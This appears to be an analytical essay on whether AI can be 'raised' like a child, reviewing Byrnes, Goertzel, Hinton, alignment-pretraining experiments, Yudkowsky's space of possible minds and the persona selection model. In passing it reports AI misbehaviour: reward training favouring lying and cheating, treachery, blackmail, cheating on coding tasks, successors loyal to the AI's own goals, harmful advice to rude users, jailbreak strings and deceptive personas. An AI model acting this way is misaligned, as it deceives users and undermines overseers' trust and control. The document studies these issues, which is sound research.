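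*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how training a model differs from raising a child. A person who sees someone skateboarding may take it up if they admire the skateboarder, or avoid it if they despise them, but either way they act on their own wishes. When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same place, and this doesn't require any wish to imitate. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour and says that nothing like it happens in brains.

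He illustrates its importance with guessed figures for a difficult mathematical proof. Before training, a model might produce the proof with probability 10^-50. Learning to predict text might raise this to 0.1%, a factor of 10^47, and all later training might raise it to 30%, a further factor of only 300. If figures like these are right, later training mostly selects among things the model already learned to do from human writing.

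A model can produce a resentful speech or a kind one because people have written plenty of both. Byrnes mentions the death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which presumably no programmer had written. This counts against Yudkowsky's argument, because some kindness can arise without anyone designing it, and so can the teenage sullenness that he thought nobody would bother to build into an AI.

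Byrnes is nevertheless more worried than most people who work on language models. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing tasks, and he thinks this favours lying and cheating whenever they help a model succeed. People who behave decently in human writing usually aren't hiding a plot, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either. He expects that to become less true as rewards shape more of a model's behaviour.

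### Later proposals

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a loving family is not enough. He mostly has in mind a future AI that learns as a brain does, from rewards, rather than by imitating text. Such an AI could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn what he wants and what queuing gets him, without feeling any urge to fit in or be kind to him. Byrnes attributes these urges in most people to innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants researchers to work out how these drives operate, remove the ones for spite and teenage rebellion if possible, and build the rest into the AI's reward function, the code that determines what it finds rewarding.

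Upbringing would still matter in this plan, since people from different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life. But Byrnes doubts that an AI's upbringing has to involve a family. An AI that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could live through 20 years in about a week, and talking with human parents would slow it down enormously. He suggests that the AI might learn from videos instead. His proposal is clearly about machinery, although nobody yet knows how to write the code.

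Ben Goertzel, who was head of research at Yudkowsky's institute in the early 2000s, is much more optimistic. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he says the most important work is to "raise our AGI mind children well enough". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He thinks an AI's character will depend on its architecture, who owns it and the tasks it first learns from. His team is building a system called Hyperon, which he says they designed for self-reflection and moral agency. But he doesn't explain how that design would produce kindness, and he assumes that developers will start their AIs off with "some version of human value system", which Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to build.

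Goertzel also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, because mammals are both smarter and more compassionate than reptiles. But mammals may have evolved compassion because they feed and protect their young, and an AI has no such evolutionary history.

In *Raising AI*, the linguist and AI researcher De Kai tells ordinary users to think of themselves as the parents of AI systems, because the systems copy them. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review of the book, approves of the metaphor but argues that users control neither a model's early training nor its values. The reviewer compares the scientists who design learning algorithms to evolution, and the engineers who train the models to early parents. On that comparison, De Kai's readers have little influence over how an AI turns out, as if they were pulling a lever that is barely connected to anything.

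Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want to change the text that a language model learns from. Developers now train a model on a huge mixture of writing in random order and try to give it values afterwards. Aydin and colleagues would use existing models to rewrite the whole collection as the experience of a single "I". Instead of just the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would get an account by someone reading it today. A kind grandfather would explain forestry and add lessons about stewardship. Simple definitions of honesty would come early and hard ethical dilemmas late. Aydin and colleagues hope this would entangle knowledge and values so closely that nobody could easily separate them.

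This proposal comes closest to the upbringing that Yudkowsky attacked. The grandfather is a lever, and the proposal relies on ordinary training to supply the machinery behind it. That isn't absurd, because training on text does change behaviour. But a model that learns to predict these conversations learns the grandfather's lines as well as the child's, and the prediction task doesn't identify either speaker as the model itself. One of the sample lessons also gives a strange reason for being good, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you." A model that adopted this reason would value kindness as a means, and might drop it once it no longer needed anyone's kindness. Aydin and colleagues report no experiments and say their method may well not be enough by itself.

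### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers give AIs "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants this because he expects any smart AI to want to stay alive and gain more control. A mother controlled by her baby is, he says, the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He adds that most AIs with the instinct wouldn't want to get rid of it, because they wouldn't want us to die.

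An agent that cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it, so the last point is sound, but only for an AI that already has the instinct. According to TechCentral.ie's summary, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that AI lacks the chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms on which human maternal instincts depend.

Animal studies support Yudkowsky's point that the machinery is specific. According to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, damage to certain brain regions makes mother rats and sheep lose interest in their young. The instinct also differs between the two species, since a mother rat is attracted to pups in general and a mother sheep to one particular lamb. Hinton presumably wants an AI that cares for all of humanity, so he needs something more like the rat's version. An AI with the sheep's version might protect its owner and ignore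 everyone else.

Thagard's objection doesn't show that only flesh can care, and Yudkowsky would reject that conclusion. Even some who agree with Thagard say that the problem with artificial emotions is "not merely the biochemical substrate", in a Psychology Today article excerpted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* Hinton needs to describe what the maternal instinct does precisely enough for an engineer to build it. So far he has supplied only the name, and without that description, "maternal instinct" is the kind of name McDermott wanted programmers to replace with G1073.

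### Changing what a model reads

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text a model first learns from affects how it later behaves. It compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, mostly from ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text with most writing about AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for the third model and behaving well in them for the fourth.

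The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training as assistants. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second set, which came from textbooks.

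| What the model read | Situations in the documents | Textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same assistant training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, while the model whose training text included stories of well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time. No programmer had written a rule for niceness into either model, so Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that only deliberate programming could produce such a difference.

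The results give less support to the idea of teaching values from the first token onward. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good stories only in the last 1% of the initial training, with about a tenth as many invented documents. After training as an assistant, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good stories throughout. The stories also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Values learned early were apparently still easy to separate from a model's skills.

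These models were small and chose between two written options, and they had none of the reinforcement learning that worries Byrnes. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. A model that picks the good answer on a questionnaire may also act differently when it has real work and tools.

One result resembles Yudkowsky's creole example. After assistant training, the model first trained on ordinary text plus stories about badly behaved AIs made bad choices less often than the model first trained on ordinary text alone. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in later training, but they say they have no clear explanation.

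## Predicting an AI by imagining yourself in its place

The idea of raising an AI like a child appeals to people partly because they can easily imagine how the child would feel. In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky criticizes this kind of imagining. He writes that AI is fundamentally about "reducing the mental to the non-mental". Decades of experience with their own minds don't teach people how to do that, because they are unaware of nearly all the work their brains do.

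Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain cooled the blood, and that this made humans, with their large brains, calm and contemplative. On that theory, an engineer could make a computer more thoughtful by chilling it. Nobody can use the theory to predict what a contemplative thing will do next, though it looks like an explanation because it names a physical cause. To make that prediction, Aristotle would have had to imagine being contemplative himself. Yudkowsky uses the term "empathic inference" for predicting another mind by putting one's own brain into the same state, instead of modelling the other mind's parts.

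Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they say that contemplation "emerges" from many neurons. Their explanation cites neurons instead of cold blood, but they still have to imagine being contemplative to predict anything. He grants that imagining yourself in another person's place may be more efficient than modelling them neuron by neuron. But this works because the two brains are alike, and an engineer can't learn from it how to build one.

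### The burglar alarm

One of Yudkowsky's examples of a real reduction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Your burglar alarm goes off, and you conclude that someone has broken in. Then you learn that there was a small earthquake, and you change your mind. Everybody reasons this way, but few people could say what their brain is doing.

Pearl's method needs only a few probabilities. In the figures that textbooks often use, the chance of a burglary is 0.001 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.002, and neither affects the other. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if there is only a burglary, 0.29 if there is only an earthquake and 0.001 if there is neither. Over a million nights, this gives roughly the following:

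| What happened | Nights | Nights with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary only | 998 | 938 |
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 1.9 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 579 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 997 |

The alarm sounds on about 2,516 nights, and 940 of them have a burglary, so an alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to about 37%. If there was also an earthquake, only the middle two rows matter. They contain about 581 alarms, 1.9 of them with a burglary, so the probability falls to about 0.3%. Pearl calls this "explaining away". In the general form quoted in *The SP theory of intelligence* (2013), if A and C would each produce B, and B has happened, learning that C is true makes A less credible.

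A programmer can turn this into a few lines of arithmetic without imagining a worried homeowner. The program also passes McDermott's test, since renaming "burglary" to G1 doesn't change its answers. But somebody has to supply the possible causes and their probabilities, because the program contains no knowledge of burglars. Yudkowsky says much the same about Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. He calls it only the first step because it doesn't explain where hypotheses come from.

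### The forecast about neural networks

Yudkowsky expected little from people who lacked such reductions and built huge neural networks "just like the human brain" instead. This was a bad forecast, since massively parallel networks now write software and do research mathematics. He had written that anyone who didn't understand conditional independence, the idea behind Pearl's method, would be unable to build an AI that reasons about causes. Language models can explain the burglar alarm example well, though nobody programmed the method into them. Their training data included Pearl's work, but their developers mostly can't say how the models do it.

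So people can build a mind without being able to predict its behavior from its parts. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that people who couldn't make such predictions would fail to build one, but his complaint that they couldn't make them still holds. He advised readers to refuse venture capital to anyone who said their AI would do something "just like humans", and to ask for an explanation that didn't refer to humans at all, which the founders of today's AI companies could hardly have given.

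Yudkowsky also pointed out that planes would fly just as well if birds had never existed. But a language model could not exist without human writing, so an explanation of what it does probably has to mention people.

### The map of possible minds

*Dreams of AI Design* explains why empathic inference doesn't help anyone build a mind, and *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* explains why it might also give wrong predictions. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture all possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot inside it, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that might be much smarter than humans but would still be people, and a larger region contains everything such minds might grow into. The sphere lies within a still larger space of processes that steer toward some result, which includes natural selection.

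"AI" therefore covers most of the map, and Yudkowsky considers the term about as informative as a single name for "everything that isn't a duck". He refuses to answer when people ask what AIs will be like. He says that people who think they know have usually either put themselves in the machine's place, or imagined it doing something, thought of reasons why they wouldn't do it themselves, and decided that no such mind could exist.

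Yudkowsky adds that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, because people and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. A reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of minds is very large but called this argument invalid. ATP synthase is a building block, he wrote, and very different living things can be made from the same blocks. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution locks old parts in place and AI designers have no such constraint. That may be so, but Goetz's point stands, because one shared part is little evidence of how similar two things are overall.

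### What the counting argument shows

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If we consider all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that no mind does.

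This is a sound warning about the word "all", except for claims that logic guarantees, such as that every one of these minds fits on a trillion-bit disk. The number itself is less informative than it seems. Most strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind, and one reader complained that Yudkowsky had given no way to tell which do. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and reproduces a version of Yudkowsky's map. It proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind with a favourite number and repeatedly copying it with the next number. The proof works, but these minds need to differ only in their favourite number, so they could all be equally kind.

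The argument shows what is possible by counting designs, but it leaves out how training works, which one has to know to say what is likely. For example, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 designs of exactly 20 bits. Suppose that training can reach only 1,000 of them, and that 0.1% of all designs, or about 1,049, have some trait. If the 1,000 were a random sample, about one would have the trait. But training doesn't pick at random, so all 1,000 could have it. Similarly, a trait found in 99.9% of designs could be missing from every mind anyone ever builds.

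### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers had discussed a space of possible minds before Yudkowsky did. Yampolskiy traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. The best-known later use is in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom also begins by describing human minds as a small cluster, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would.

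Bostrom's paper defends the orthogonality thesis, which Bensinger relied on. According to the thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can still accept the thesis, because a machine might plan brilliantly without grasping those truths. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

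Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that any particular combination would be easy to build, so it has the same limit as the counting argument. Elsewhere, though, he claims that an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Language models don't fit this claim well, because a model trained on human writing picks up human-like habits long before anyone gives it a single goal.

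Bostrom also thought people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do. If its designers were competent, it would pursue the goal they gave it. If they had copied a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. With almost any goal, it would have reasons to stay in existence and keep that goal.

### Which minds can training reach?

Yudkowsky described the map again on a podcast in 2023, comparing humans to cars of the same make in slightly different colours. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who puts the probability of doom at about 5%, called the picture extremely misleading. He argues that real things in a space with many dimensions occupy only a few thin regions of it, so we can learn little about them from the size of the whole space.

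Pope gives two reasons why the minds people can build soon occupy so little of the space of possible minds. The first is that few learning methods work well. Researchers have tried many others, such as evolving network designs and letting networks edit their own connections, mostly with poor results. Pope thinks the methods that succeeded resemble the brain's, since both learn mainly by predicting what comes next and, to a lesser extent, from reward. The second reason is that most of the training data is human text from the web, which narrows the range further.

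He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network with nearly 30 million. This suggests that training explores few of the directions open to it. It doesn't show that the result is anything like a person, since a small region of the space of possible minds can be far from human minds. The argument for that resemblance has to rest on the human text used in training.

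Jacob Cannell, another critic, bases his argument almost entirely on the text AI is trained on. Engineers can copy much of what one network does by training a second network on the first one's inputs and outputs, a method called distillation. Cannell says that training on the internet distills human minds in the same way, and that he and others had therefore expected AI to have human quirks, such as a weakness for flattery and trouble multiplying large numbers. He considers the range of possible minds irrelevant. He thinks this removes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an alien mind by default, but he doesn't think it makes AI safe.

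Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *If AIs are trained on human data* that human data make an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but that "this doesn't help much". They write that monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with a few typos than the complete works of Shakespeare, but will still never produce that act. This comparison assumes what Pope denies, since monkeys type at random, whereas a language model trained on *Hamlet* can recite it.

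Byrnes has a better reply, because he accepts that today's models are human-like and explains why that might end. He thinks the change may already be starting, because developers rely more and more on rewards. Learning from text gives a model some behaviour that is reliably nice, a little that is nice only until it has a chance to betray people, and a lot that is erratic. When developers then reward niceness, they remove the erratic behaviour but can't tell the other two kinds apart. When they reward success at difficult tasks, the treacherous behaviour grows. His evidence is that heavy users report newer reasoning models lying and cheating more than older models did. This is weak evidence for such a large claim, but he does explain what would have to change for models to stop being human-like, which the map does not.

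### Assistants as characters

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, recommend something close to empathic inference in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a language model learns to simulate all sorts of characters because it has to predict what they will write, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They are wary of treating the network as a person, but they think it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, as readers do with a character in a novel. In their view, developers choosing a training example should ask what sort of person would give that answer. Their account would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too.

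AI models sometimes talk or act as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seems to get worse when it does.

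In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded this. The model had presumably learned from human writing that the stock character of a bad AI wants to make paperclips, which is Yudkowsky's standard example of an inhuman goal.

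Studies of models' internal activity also support the idea. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content in this activity equally well before and after assistant training, so the model must learn to represent emotion from the original text. Researchers have also found a direction in the activity that measures how much a model is behaving as the Assistant. This direction exists before assistant training, and the Assistant lies near helpful, professional human characters. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), however, Llama 3.3 70B drifts away from the Assistant as it talks with a simulated user in emotional distress.

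*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking turns rude, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, up from 0.3% before training, and in none with polite users. In related experiments, models copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and characters with a Yale sweatshirt or a Harvard mug more than characters from less famous universities.

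People take revenge too, but they don't learn to do it the way the model did. Nobody starts giving rude strangers dangerous advice about wiring because 100 of the last 6,000 stories they read had a vengeful adviser. The researchers add that their result may conflict with the persona selection model, since the stories contained no AIs, and the model presumably shouldn't learn much about the Assistant from a story about a human.

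### Conduct unlike any person's

Language models also make mistakes that people don't. Some have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and said yes. Researchers have found strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests.

Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novel whose hero says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. On their account, the network portrays a sensible person but lacks the ability to do so accurately. This is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to test, since one can attribute any strange behaviour to an inaccurate portrayal.

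*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that AIs steer in "alien directions", and their examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. The paper accepts that these are good reasons to worry about AI, but points out that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all things people do.

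An experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain with a character. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before assistant training was typically close to even. The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the user was speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, or that the network has acquired preferences of its own.

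Empathic inference could also fail if there is no single character to imagine. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the worry that an assistant is a patchwork of many people's traits and may value things nobody intended. Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics came up. Both that character and the usual one would be telling the truth, but the system as a whole would deceive its users. Someone who imagined being either character would find no intention to deceive.

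Assistant training also adds abilities that the original model lacked. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a trained assistant can tell its own writing from that of people and other models after a sentence or two, which models without such training cannot do. Networks have also learned superhuman chess and Go without human games, so their training contained no human character to imagine. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after the text-prediction stage would leave more room for goals that belong to no character. Such training grew substantially in 2025, but they did not find that their model predicted assistants' behaviour less well.
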